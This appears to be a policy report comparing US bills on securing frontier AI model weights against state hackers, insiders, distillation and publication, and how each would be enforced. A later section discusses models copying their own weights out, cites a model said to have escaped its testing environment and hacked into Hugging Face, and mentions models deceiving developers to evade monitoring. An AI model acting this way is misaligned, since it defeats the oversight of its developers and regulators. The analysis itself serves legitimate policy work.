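Evaluators who work in the building could notice things that an annual auditor would miss, such as a former employee's account that still works, but only if somebody had told them to look. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, and it also stages mock attacks on each plant at least once every three years to test whether the plant could fight off intruders. CAISI could similarly have government hackers try to reach the weights while its evaluators kept testing the models.

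### Approval before release

Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime and say it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Independent verification organizations would evaluate the models, as they would under the revised FRONTIER Act. Schiff will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill in January.

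In September, Senator Schiff made the case for legislation in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), arguing that Congress had already failed by letting social media companies regulate themselves. Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law to require them at every company, not just the willing ones.

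Companies want to sell their models, so a regulator that could refuse them a license over poor security could probably get them to improve it quickly. This would be a much stronger incentive to secure models than the Romney bill offered, because that bill's reviewers could block a model only for the risks the model itself posed. But the regulator would have this power only if the law let it consider security in licensing decisions.

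Even then, a license would do little to secure a model that the company never tries to release or that the regulator rejects. The company would still have the files, and a hostile government might want a model that is too dangerous for the public. Rejection would help somewhat, because the company wouldn't need copies on all the servers that handle customers' requests, and fewer copies are easier to guard. A sensible licensing law would also set conditions for storing a rejected model.

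### Two bills built around testing

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program, and developers could not deploy an advanced system without taking part. The department would look for dangers such as loss of control and foreign adversaries using a model as a weapon. The bill would start with testing and leave most decisions about safeguards for later. About a year after enactment, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

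The Energy Department is a reasonable choice for the most sensitive tests. Its laboratories design nuclear weapons, so their staff can tell whether a model's answer about a warhead is accurate, and the laboratories have classified facilities where staff can check.

In the House, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, have proposed the American AI Security Act, which also centers on government testing. Although the bill has "security" in its name, testing what a model can do would not show whether a spy could copy it.

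Testing is popular partly because some developers accept it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei urged Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks before release. Amodei was not endorsing the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, and disclosing a company's own tests is a much lighter requirement than submitting to government tests.

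### Why doesn't testing a model secure its weights?

In a typical test, evaluators give a model questions or tasks and grade what it does. They may ask for help growing a dangerous virus, or tell the model to break into a practice network. The results depend on the weights and the software around them, so they would be the same no matter who had the server password or whether the company had left a second copy on a badly protected machine.

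To find out whether the weights are secure, someone has to examine the company by finding every copy, checking who can open it, and trying to extract one. Most people who are good at this don't write tests about viruses.

A good result on a release test can be falsely reassuring, because the test usually measures a model that refuses dangerous requests, and a thief can train those refusals away. To estimate how much harm a theft could do, evaluators should test a version without the refusals and assume the thief will also spend some time improving it.

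Used this way, testing helps with security because it shows which weights need the most protection. Guarding every model as heavily as one that can plan a cyberattack would be wasteful. Evaluators can also test whether a model can find its own weights and copy them to another computer, which is one way weights could be taken without a human thief.

Security that starts when evaluators report their results would still come too late to protect earlier copies of the model. Developers save these copies throughout training so that a crash doesn't destroy months of work. A late copy may be nearly as capable as the finished model, and it exists before anyone has run the final tests.

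### Does giving officials access create another copy?

The risk depends on how the officials work. It is lowest when they send questions over a secure connection and read the answers, as a customer would, because the weights stay where they are. This is enough for many tests, but the officials can't see what is happening inside the model, and they can test it without its refusals only if the company lets them train it or supplies a version that doesn't refuse.

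Evaluators can get deeper access without creating another copy of the weights outside the company if they use its own machines, on its premises, to retrain a model or examine its internal workings. The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators seem well placed to work this way. They would be additional insiders, however, and a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit them just as it could employees. The government should therefore vet its evaluators carefully and give them only the access their tests require.

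The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Department ask a developer for whatever it needed for its tests, including the model's weights, training data and code. Moving the weights to a government computer creates another copy, but it lets officials test the model on classified subjects without showing the company the questions. Officials could instead bring the questions to the company, but only if it had a suitable classified facility.

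Governments can hold frontier weights in practice. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The model was meant for scientific research rather than a safety test, but the security problem is the same.

A government copy of the weights could be more or less secure than a company's, depending on where it is kept. A classified network at a weapons laboratory is probably harder to break into than most companies' systems, but an ordinary office network may not be. The SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts would both put their regulator in the Commerce Department, where Chinese hackers got into then-Secretary Gina Raimondo's email in 2023. If one agency collected weights from every leading developer, a spy could also steal all of them in one operation.

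The safest rule would be to test models on the developer's machines by default. If officials could show that a classified test required transferring the weights, they could take one copy, but they would have to keep it on a network as secure as the developer's and delete it after the test. Congress should write this rule into any bill that gives officials access, because an agency in a hurry will be tempted to ask for the weights first and work out how to store them later.

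### Hazard levels borrowed from laboratories and nuclear plants

A regulator also needs a way to decide how much protection each model requires. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper, proposes published hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The idea comes from the categories governments use for nuclear material and dangerous microbes. The paper is a proposal for regulators, not a bill before Congress.

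Those two systems treat theft very differently. Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4 and mainly prevent accidents that could harm researchers or people nearby. At level 1, a student can work with harmless bacteria on an open bench. At level 4, where laboratories handle viruses such as Ebola, researchers wear sealed suits or work through gloves built into a cabinet. The United States uses separate rules, the select agent regulations, to keep the most dangerous microbes away from thieves and terrorists.

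The nuclear categories are largely meant to prevent theft. The NRC sorts material by how useful it would be for building a bomb. Two kilograms of plutonium is enough for the top category, which requires the heaviest protection, and smaller amounts fall into lower categories. This is a better example for model weights than biosafety, because a scheme modeled only on biosafety would cover how to keep a model from escaping or causing an accident but might do very little to prevent theft by a bribed engineer.

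Companies have already tried something similar. In 2023, Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels and included stronger security for weights among the third level's requirements. A federal version would apply the same scale to every developer, and a company could not relax it when a level became inconvenient.

Measurement is the difficult part. Unlike plutonium, a model's ability to help with a cyberattack can't be weighed, so the level would have to come from tests. A developer that wanted to avoid the cost of a higher level would hope for a low score. A model's level could also rise after the tests if someone found a better way of using it. The regulator could reduce this problem by giving every new model at least the level of the developer's best existing one until the tests were complete. That would also protect the model during training, before final results exist.

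Hazard levels would also fix a weakness in the SAFE AI Act. If CAISI had to publish the levels and the safeguards for each, companies could start building their defenses before they had a model that needed them. A standard that officials applied case by case would give companies much less warning.

### Is the law too slow, or too quick to stop things?

Hashim and colleagues think the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill on July 1, 2027, those measures would begin in January 2029. By comparison, the White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026.

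The emergency power would not fill this gap for weights, because an order can make a company stop running a model but would not stop a thief from running a stolen copy.

There is a case for the 18 months, because a company can't move its weights to an isolated network in a week, and the top security level might take five years of research, according to the talk that put most companies at SL2 or SL3. So for security, when the duty starts matters less than when companies learn what it will require. Congress could keep the 18 months and require the government to publish its security standards in the first six.

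Beyer said Congress must "tackle AI safety swiftly" and also get it right, and that the sponsors were still asking experts for comments. This describes the dilemma fairly but does little to resolve it. Jacobs said the bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes," which would help if CAISI can revise its standards without a new law. But passing the first law may take a while. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by mid-September. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) said lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development but warned that the path might not be quick.

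Companies, by contrast, worry that testing and approval will delay their releases. This is a reasonable objection to the MONITOR Act, especially if approval takes months and foreign competitors don't need it, but a weak one to security standards, because a company can keep selling a model while it improves its protection of the weights. Strict access rules would cause some delay if they slowed researchers down, but good security would have that effect no matter who required it.

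### Could the government do the work?

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised the problem of capacity in its review of OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI rules. It found that the blueprint's obligations form a sequence, although they read like a list, and that the most important steps, including evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits, depend on methods that don't exist yet. The SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts have the same problem, since requiring every model to pass a test achieves little until a good test exists.

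Money and staff are also limits. With a team of ten at each of six companies, CAISI would need sixty evaluators who understood frontier models, passed a background check and were willing to work for much less than the companies pay. The MONITOR Act would avoid some of this hiring by using private organizations, though the regulator would still need people who could judge the quality of the evaluations.

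Lack of government capacity is a weaker objection to weight security standards than to testing. The NSA and CISA already employ people who break into networks to find their flaws, and these people would not have to wait for a new science of model evaluation. RAND's experts disagreed about how to stop the most capable states, but hardly anyone disputes basics such as limiting access and monitoring for large data transfers. CAISI could start with weight security, using borrowed staff.

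Supporters reply that the alternative is to trust the companies. Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself." In September 2026, ARI (2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and many other organizations in a letter urging the Senate to let the government set binding standards. They wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers can really tell whether companies follow best practices, "or even their own commitments to security and safety."

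This is a convincing argument for outside checks, but it doesn't show that a new office could do them well. A bad inspection might be worse than none if it made everyone less careful. That objection supports a larger budget at least as much as it supports abandoning inspections. Congress would be unwise to create the duties now and delay the funding to another year.

Some in the industry object to any inspection. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported complaints about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements." Companies would presumably object more to evaluators stationed inside them. They have a good point about data, and officials could address it by reading the most sensitive material on site and leaving it there.

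### What about developers who publish their weights?

Requiring approval before release would restrict open-weight developers the most. A company that runs its model on its own machines can add a filter or withdraw the model after release, but a developer cannot do either once it has published the weights. Users can also remove an open-weight model's refusals, so a careful regulator would have to judge the model without them and would probably reject some models that it would allow a company to offer as a service.

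That could be the right result for a model that would help someone build a weapon. For less dangerous models it would be a loss, because universities and small companies study and adapt open-weight models when they can't afford to train their own. Foreign developers would also keep publishing theirs. An approval rule based on hazard levels could exempt models at the lower levels.

The SAFE AI Act's liability rules raise a similar difficulty because, according to Hashim and colleagues, developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company can monitor a model on its own servers but not one that someone else has downloaded and altered. Unless the final text says who is responsible after such changes, cautious developers may stop publishing weights even if doing so remains legal. The sponsors' announcement does not discuss open-weight models,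 so the comments they have requested could help them address this point.

Weight security rules need not burden open-weight developers much, since the SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts could cover only nonpublic weights, as the July FRONTIER Act does. But before publication, open-weight developers should have to protect their weights like any other developer. Someone who steals the weights a month early gets the model before testing is finished, when the developer or the government may still decide that it is too dangerous to publish.

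## Which attackers and which assets does each text cover?

The texts differ widely in how they define the attacker, the stolen property and the models covered, partly because their sponsors worried about different dangers. Whether a security rule helps against a particular theft depends on these definitions. The table compares the six texts that deal most directly with theft. "Arguable" means that a text has broader wording that could include the asset.

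| | Romney bill | House playbook bill | Senate guidance bill | Section 6601 | Section 1513 | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | None named | States and "other highly resourced actors" | The same, mainly foreign ones | "Nation-state adversaries" | "Cyber threat actors" | Anyone without authorization |
| Models | Over 10^26 operations, accessible in the US | Those the NSA director judges a grave threat if stolen | The same, plus the supply chain of any AI | "Advanced" AI | Those the Defense Department acquires | Over 10^26 operations; plans for large developers only |
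| Weights | Named | Named | Named | Arguable | Named | Named, if nonpublic |
| Architectures | Arguable | Named | Named | Arguable | Arguable | No |
| Algorithmic insights | Arguable | Named | Named | Arguable | Named | No |
| Training data | Arguable | Arguable | Named | Arguable | Named | No |
| Source code | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Named | No |
| Computing environments | No | Named | Named | Arguable | Arguable | No |
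| Supply chain | No | No | Named | Named | Named | No |

### Who counts as an attacker?

The House playbook bill is aimed at states and "other highly resourced actors" capable of stealing AI technology. It doesn't specify how much money or skill an actor needs, or require the actor to be foreign. A large criminal group would probably count and an American competitor might, but a lone hacker would not. The Senate guidance bill has nearly the same definition, but its main instruction concerns "foreign threat actors," which excludes the American competitor.

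Section 6601 is narrower and mentions only nation-state adversaries. The amendment doesn't list the countries or specify whether a private company in one of them counts. This matters little for ordinary break-ins, because defenses that stop a state's hackers will also stop criminals who use the same methods, but it matters more for people who don't need to break in, such as customers and employees.

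A heading in section 1513 refers to "highly capable cyber threat actors," but in the text below it, "highly capable" describes the AI systems, and the attackers are just "cyber threat actors." The Defense Department could therefore plan for weaker attackers too, although the comparison with national security systems suggests that Congress was thinking mostly of foreign states. The section's clause on insider threats covers only the department's own workforce. A contractor's engineer who stole the weights would fall under a different clause, on "unintended exposure or theft."

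The Romney bill's section on weight standards doesn't name any attackers. The bill's findings mention terrorists and hostile regimes, but as groups that might use AI to cause harm rather than steal it.

The July FRONTIER Act covers any "unauthorized" access, whether by a foreign spy or a curious employee. But the developer decides who is authorized, so a company that lets 3,000 engineers open the weights would have fewer incidents to report than a stricter competitor. The Under Secretary could fix this by making access limits a minimum requirement for plans.

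### What can a thief take?

The 2025 bills define "technology theft" as any unauthorized acquisition, replication or appropriation of a covered AI system or its components. They list models, weights, architectures and "core algorithmic insights" as examples. The definition covers theft "through any means," including hacking, insiders and side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as a computer's electricity use. The list of examples omits training data and source code, but it is not exhaustive.

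The Senate bill covers training data and computing environments because it includes them in its definition of the AI supply chain. That definition applies to "any" AI system, even a harmless one, so the NSA could write about a widely used piece of training software without first showing that a dangerous model depends on it.

Section 1513 lists the most assets. Besides weights, source code, data and methods, it covers the software that tests whether a system is trustworthy. This addition is sensible because someone who has the tests can learn what they miss.

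The FRONTIER Act covers the fewest assets. It covers only model weights, which it defines as numbers in a frontier model that training adjusts and that help turn inputs into outputs. It does not cover the code that runs the model. The June draft dealt with a little more, though not by regulating developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* says that CAISI would write voluntary guidelines on supply chain threats and tampering, and the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* mentions a study of data center security.

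The July bill's narrow list fits its purpose, which is to prevent catastrophes rather than protect trade secrets. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk can come from a developer's "storage" of a model as well as its use, so a developer that stored a model badly would be creating a catastrophic risk if a thief could use the model to build a weapon. Stolen training methods are less immediately dangerous because the thief still has to build a model with them.

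### What brings a model under each text?

Suppose a laboratory with $20 million in revenue and no military customers trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and the model is better than human experts at breaking into computers. The Romney bill and the FRONTIER Act would not cover the model, because it took too little computing power to train. Section 1513 wouldn't either, because the Defense Department hasn't acquired it. The 2025 bills could cover it, and it is presumably "advanced" enough for section 6601, but those texts are only advisory.

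A big advantage of a threshold based on computing power is that a developer knows before training starts whether its model will cross it, and can build defenses in time. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. The threshold would miss this laboratory's model and include a larger one with no dangerous abilities.

The 2025 bills instead cover AI whose capabilities the NSA director thinks would pose a "grave national security threat" in the wrong hands. Their examples include matching or exceeding human experts in biological weapons, hacking, persuasion or self-improvement. This is a better test of what needs protection, but nobody can apply it with confidence until the model exists. The bills also don't require the director to announce which models qualify. That is acceptable for voluntary advice, but if companies could be fined, they would need to know whether their models qualify.

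Under the FRONTIER Act, company size determines who needs a plan. Size is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford an audit, but it's a poor guide to whose weights are dangerous. A defense contract is even less reliable for judging danger, because two equally capable models could face very different rules if the department bought only one of them.

### State hackers copy an unreleased model

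If a foreign intelligence service broke into a developer's network and copied a model that only the company's staff had used, Section 6601 would apply, since it deals with "theft or sabotage by nation-state adversaries." The 2025 bills would also apply if the NSA director considered the model dangerous enough. Coverage under the three texts does not depend on whether the developer has released the model.

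The FRONTIER Act would cover the weights because they are "nonpublic." A large developer would need a plan to protect them, and any frontier developer would have to report a theft.

The bill may not cover copies stolen during training, however. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If the hackers took a copy that the developer had saved at 8 × 10^25 operations, the company could argue that it had not lost a frontier model. The bill does count a company as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training," so the sponsors probably wanted to cover the whole process, but they should say so in the bill.

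The Romney bill's standards would have applied if the model was "accessible to users in the United States," but it is unclear whether those users would have included the company's own staff. Section 1513 would apply only if the Defense Department had acquired the model, which is unlikely before release unless the department had ordered a special version.

### An employee leaves with training methods

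The FRONTIER Act would not apply if an engineer took a job elsewhere and brought along detailed notes on how the old employer trains its models, but no model weights. The old employer would not need a plan to prevent this or have to report it.

If an employee takes notes to a new employer, the 2025 bills cover both the notes, as "core algorithmic insights," and the method, as an insider threat. The outcome then depends on whether the new employer is a highly resourced actor, such as a foreign government laboratory or a large Chinese company, rather than a five-person start-up. Under section 6601, the notes would probably qualify as part of the "development or product lifecycle," but the law would clearly apply only if a state were involved.

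Section 1513 fits training methods best, because it names "details of any methods and algorithms" used to develop a system. It applies only to systems the Defense Department acquires, but a company often trains all its models in much the same way, so a contractor might have to protect methods it also uses for its commercial models. The Romney bill would have left the decision to CISA, which could have treated training methods as "other sensitive information."

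Any rule on this subject has to allow engineers to use their general skills in a new job. The 2025 bills refer to "unauthorized" appropriation but don't distinguish those skills from secrets. Trade secret law already deals with that problem, and the NSA doesn't need to solve it to give useful advice on who should see the most sensitive research.

### A rival distills a model through its public interface

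According to Johnson, distillation campaigns may use hundreds of throwaway or resold accounts and send thousands or millions of prompts. The weights never leave the developer's computers, so the FRONTIER Act would not apply. The Romney bill's standards probably wouldn't have applied either, since answers sold to customers are unlikely to count as "sensitive information." Section 1513 protects a system's components and doesn't mention its answers.

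The 2025 bills cover distillation because they count the "exploitation of public interfaces" as theft. Congress left that definition out of the section 6601 amendment, which refers to "technology theft" without defining it. Whether the amendment covers distillation is also uncertain because the usual culprit is a company rather than a state. The NSA could still argue that a public interface is part of a model's "product lifecycle," and it would be odd for its guidance to ignore a method that the US government accuses Chinese companies of using.

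Other bills would punish those who copy models. Senator Bill Hagerty introduced one of them, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act of 2026*, on August 5, 2026, with another Republican and two Democrats. The White House had raised concerns about Chinese distillation weeks earlier, according to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026).

The bill calls distillation a "model extraction attack," which means extracting a closed model's capabilities, without permission, in order to build or improve another model. The copier must also have evaded access controls, used false credentials, or violated terms of service that specifically forbid this use. Officials could infer the copier's purpose from evidence such as the number of questions or the coordinated use of many accounts.

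The Commerce Department would have 180 days to identify foreign copiers and the foreign sellers of fraudulent accounts who help them. It would publish a list of the copiers and put both groups on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed foreign companies. The president would have to freeze any of their property under U.S. jurisdiction. The president could waive either penalty by certifying to Congress that the waiver was in the national interest.

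The bill covers any foreign person who attempts such an attack, not only those from China or Russia. It would not penalize an American rival for doing the same thing. The bill also sets no minimum scale, despite having "large-scale" in its name. Read literally, it could cover a British graduate student who trained a tiny model on a chatbot's answers in breach of the terms of service. Commerce would presumably ignore the student, but Congress would do better to set a minimum.

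The BLADE Act might also apply to some thefts of weights. Its opening section lists weights among the "model capabilities" that attackers acquire, and a hacker who copies them has evaded access controls. The definition seems to fit if the hacker then builds a new model from the stolen one, but it fits less well if the hacker only runs the copy.

The bill imposes no security duty on developers. Companies would decide whether to advise Commerce, report attacks through a confidential channel, or follow the best practices that Commerce publishes. A developer could continue to sell access with weak identity checks and let the government pursue whoever abused it. The sponsors can fairly reply that developers already want to stop rivals from copying their models, and that strict identity checks would inconvenience many honest customers. But the threat of sanctions will do little to deter a company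 that the United States has already cut off from its technology.

Related bills also rely on penalties or voluntary cooperation:

- The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* on April 22. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, it would require assessments and a public list of those responsible, and would authorize sanctions.
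- A July bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks would let developers share information about distillation and other security threats, with safeguards against anticompetitive behavior, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026).
- The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides proposed in October, would have NIST define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards against those from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

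Harrigan told Johnson that developers who copy models can stay six to 12 months behind American companies while spending 5 to 10 percent as much. If so, a company might copy a dangerous model using far fewer than 10^26 operations. The copy would then fall below the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and its maker would not need a plan to protect it.

### A model copies its own weights out

When a model copies its own weights without human direction, there is no human thief, so the definition of an attacker matters. Section 6601 does not clearly apply, because the model is not a nation-state adversary. The 2025 bills count "replication" by any means as theft, but they would have the NSA defend against states and other highly resourced actors, which poorly describes a model. The bills list "model autonomy" as a dangerous capability, but only as a reason to protect such models from thieves.

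The texts that don't depend on an attacker better cover a model that copies its own weights. The Romney bill's standards had to "safeguard" weights, so CISA could have covered self-copying. Section 1513 refers to "unintended exposure" as well as theft. The FRONTIER Act covers any "unauthorized modification or transfer" and would require a developer to report self-copying as exfiltration.

A model can also escape while its weights stay on the developer's computers, if it controls other machines from there. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol left its testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Rules on weight security would not cover an attack that leaves the weights in place, but the FRONTIER Act would treat it as a loss of control.

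The July bill also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft had no such provision. The addition could help address self-copying, since a model might have to hide what it was doing before it could copy itself.

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the SAFE AI Act's liability rules would probably apply to a model that copied itself onto another company's server without permission. This could give developers another reason to prevent such escapes.

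### A developer publishes its weights

None of these texts treats publishing weights on purpose as theft, because the developer has authorized everyone to take them. The 2025 bills cover models that would be dangerous if "acquired or stolen," and an adversary can acquire an open-weight model by downloading it. But advice on preventing theft would be useless once the weights are public.

The FRONTIER Act excludes public weights from the security plan, but it counts "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification. The developer would therefore have to publish a report that includes any assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The Romney bill went further by defining deployment to include releasing an open-source model, so the government could have reviewed and blocked such a release like any other deployment.

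Section 1513 makes no exception for public weights. A contractor that runs an open-weight model for the Defense Department would still have to secure it, even though anyone can download the original. The requirement makes sense because the department needs to know that nobody has altered its copy. Since the law requires security in proportion to the risk, the contractor should concentrate on preventing tampering and put almost no effort into secrecy.

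The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "nonpublic," so if a thief published a model's weights, the developer could argue that it no longer had to protect the copies on its own servers. The BLADE Act avoids this problem with a test of whether the owner willingly shared the information. The FRONTIER Act should use the same test, because a leak may be incomplete or hard to find, and the developer's own copies would still need protection from tampering.

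### Which differences matter in practice?

The most important difference between the texts is what triggers a binding duty. Section 1513 has the best list of assets and is already law, but a company can avoid it by not selling to the Defense Department. The FRONTIER Act would cover many of the companies that section 1513 misses, but it would protect only their weights.

The FRONTIER Act's focus on weights is mostly defensible. An auditor can check who opened a file but not who remembers how to train a model, so a fine for losing training methods would be hard to apply fairly. But companies also keep source code in files, so Congress could easily add it to the plans.

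The wording of section 6601 matters less, because it binds no company and the NSA can interpret it broadly. The guidance should cover insiders, distillation and models that copy themselves. The NSA can include all three under the current wording, since a foreign state could exploit any of them.

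## How would each text be enforced?

A law can make companies protect their weights only if someone checks their defenses, the law defines a violation, and violating it is worse for a company than complying. The NSA guidance meets none of these conditions, while the strongest bills would let the government stop a model.

| Text | Who checks | What counts as a violation | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
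| NSA guidance (section 6601 and the 2025 bills) | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing |
| Section 1513 | The contractor, approved assessors or the Defense Department | Breaking a contract's security terms, or lying about them | Lost contracts, damages for false claims |
| Romney bill | A Commerce office, if it chose to | Failing to implement CISA's standards | Fines, court orders |
| July FRONTIER Act | Private auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Failing to follow the plan or report a theft | Fines, court orders; emergency orders for imminent dangers |
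| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Failing to meet federal safety requirements | Fines, blocked models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Releasing a model without approval | No release |

### Advice that nobody can violate

A developer that ignored the NSA's guidance would break no law, but the guidance could gain some legal force indirectly. The Defense Department could copy parts of it into the contract terms that section 1513 calls for. If a stolen model caused a disaster and the victims sued the developer for negligence, a jury might ask why the company had ignored the guidance. But the victims would have to show that the attacker had used the stolen copy, and they would struggle to rely on any guidance the NSA had classified.

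### How a defense contract binds a supplier

Section 1513 would put AI security terms into the Defense Department's standard contract clauses, the DFARS. Companies that signed would be contractually bound to follow the security practices, and the department could use its ordinary remedies against any that didn't. It could end the contract, decline to renew it or, in serious cases, bar the company from government work, usually for up to three years.

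Under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program, a bidder can't win a contract without the required certification level. At level 1, a company assesses itself every year against 15 basic practices. Level 2 has 110 requirements, and for many contracts an accredited private assessor must check them every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements aimed at advanced attackers, and Defense Department assessors check them. At every level, a senior company official must affirm each year that the company still complies.

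Section 1513's framework must build on such programs, so the department could, for example, add requirements for model weights to level 3. Its own staff would then inspect the most capable systems, though they would need new skills.

Enforcement will take time. Ferraro (2026), in *CMMC For AI?*, notes that CMMC began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defense act and became final only in the autumn of 2025, when many contractors were still unprepared. At that pace, the AI terms would reach contracts around the end of 2031, though they may arrive sooner because the department now has a working program to build on. Ferraro also thinks the department buys so much that its terms could become the standard for the wider AI market.

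### What does a false statement of compliance cost?

A contractor that lies about its security can lose the contract and also be sued under the False Claims Act. Under that law, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money owes three times the government's loss, plus roughly $14,000 to $28,000 per claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so an executive can't avoid liability by signing the annual affirmation without asking any questions. An employee who sues over the fraud on the government's behalf usually receives 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered.

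The defense contractor MORSECORP shows how this works. In 2021 it gave itself a security score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant told the company in 2022 that its real score was −142, but MORSECORP didn't correct it until after it was subpoenaed in 2023. The company settled for $4.6 million in 2025, and the whistleblower received $851,000.

The sums could be much larger for AI developers. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave four of them contracts worth up to $200 million each. If a court counted the whole value of such a contract as the government's loss, triple damages would be at most $600 million. The government would also have to prove that the false statement mattered to its decision to pay. Cybersecurity settlements have been far smaller.

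The law punishes contractors for lying about their security, not for having weak security. A contractor that openly reports a missing control may lose the contract but hasn't made a false claim. This sensibly encourages disclosure, since the department can only deal with weaknesses it knows about.

### Fines, court orders and prison in the Romney bill

Section 9 of the Romney bill set a fine of up to $1 million a day for failing to comply with any part of the act. The bill said the under secretary "shall issue" the fine, which suggests that the office would have had to fine every violation it found. But the bill set no minimum or formula, so the fine could have been tiny. A data center owner who forgot to report a building would have faced the same maximum as a developer that ignored all of CISA's security standards.

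The attorney general could separately have asked a federal court for "appropriate relief," which would normally mean an order to do what the law requires, such as installing a missing control. The order might have mattered more than the fine, because a rich company can decide that a delay is worth $1 million a day, but a judge can keep increasing the penalties for defying an order until the company complies.

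The prison term of up to ten years applied to only one offense, knowingly deploying a model that the under secretary had prohibited. An executive who knowingly left a model's weights on an unprotected server could not have gone to prison under this bill. Lying about it to the Commerce Department could have led to prison, because a general federal law already makes knowingly false statements to the government a crime, normally punishable by up to five years.

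### Who could sue under the FRONTIER Act?

The July bill uses the same $1 million figure as the Romney bill but applies it to each violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A developer that broke three separate promises in its security plan could owe $3 million a day. The Romney bill's limit seems to have applied to the company, however many rules it broke.

The Commerce Department couldn't impose these fines itself. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who had opted in to receive incident reports, would have to sue. Either could also ask for a court order. Letting states sue is useful because a federal administration might not want to punish a company it likes. However, a federal suit over the same violations would pause the state's case, and a binding settlement could end it.

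These prosecutors may not have the evidence they need. A large developer must send its annual audit report to the attorney general but may first redact anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, which probably includes most of the auditor's findings about weights. The Under Secretary of Commerce gets an unredacted copy. Congress should let the attorney general see that copy too, as the bill already does for the verifiers' reports on very large developers.

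The bill is also weaker than it looks when a licensed verifier finds a very large developer's plan inadequate. The developer can be fined for failing to answer the verifier, but the section on verification doesn't list failing to fix the problem as a finable violation. The developer could be fined for that only if the weakness also violated the plan itself or, probably, the government's minimum requirements for plans.

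Victims usually couldn't sue a verifier that wrongly approved a developer's defenses, either. The bill makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over catastrophes unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms would take the work, since a single lawsuit could bankrupt them. But this immunity is so broad that a careless verifier would have little to fear except losing its license.

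### Orders to stop a model

The July bill has a second, much harsher set of penalties for defying an emergency order. If a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk," the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. The process would have two stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. It has ten days to request a hearing.
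2. After the hearing, or if nobody asks for one, the Secretary can issue a final order for 90 days and renew it based on new findings. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

Violating an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. A person who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, 2026) adds that no federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way.

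An order could make the use of a model conditional on "specified safeguards or security measures." For example, if the FBI found foreign hackers inside a developer's network, the Secretary might suspend internal use until the company moved the weights to an isolated system. An executive who willfully ignored the order could go to prison, a penalty the Romney bill did not allow for violations involving weight security.

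However, the power to issue emergency orders may not cover a model that sits unused on a badly protected server. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes the danger from storing a model, but the section on emergency orders mentions only development, deployment and internal use. Adding "storage" to that section would fix this. Even then, the Secretary would have to show that the danger was imminent, which would be hard if the company merely had poor security and nobody was known to be attacking it.

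The three proposals from late 2026 also include blocking powers. The SAFE AI Act would create civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. The announcement gives no penalty amounts, so the sponsors can still set them high enough to matter to a large company. Under the MONITOR Act, the main threat to developers is that the regulator withholds approval, which could cost them far more than any of these fines.

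### Is being robbed a violation?

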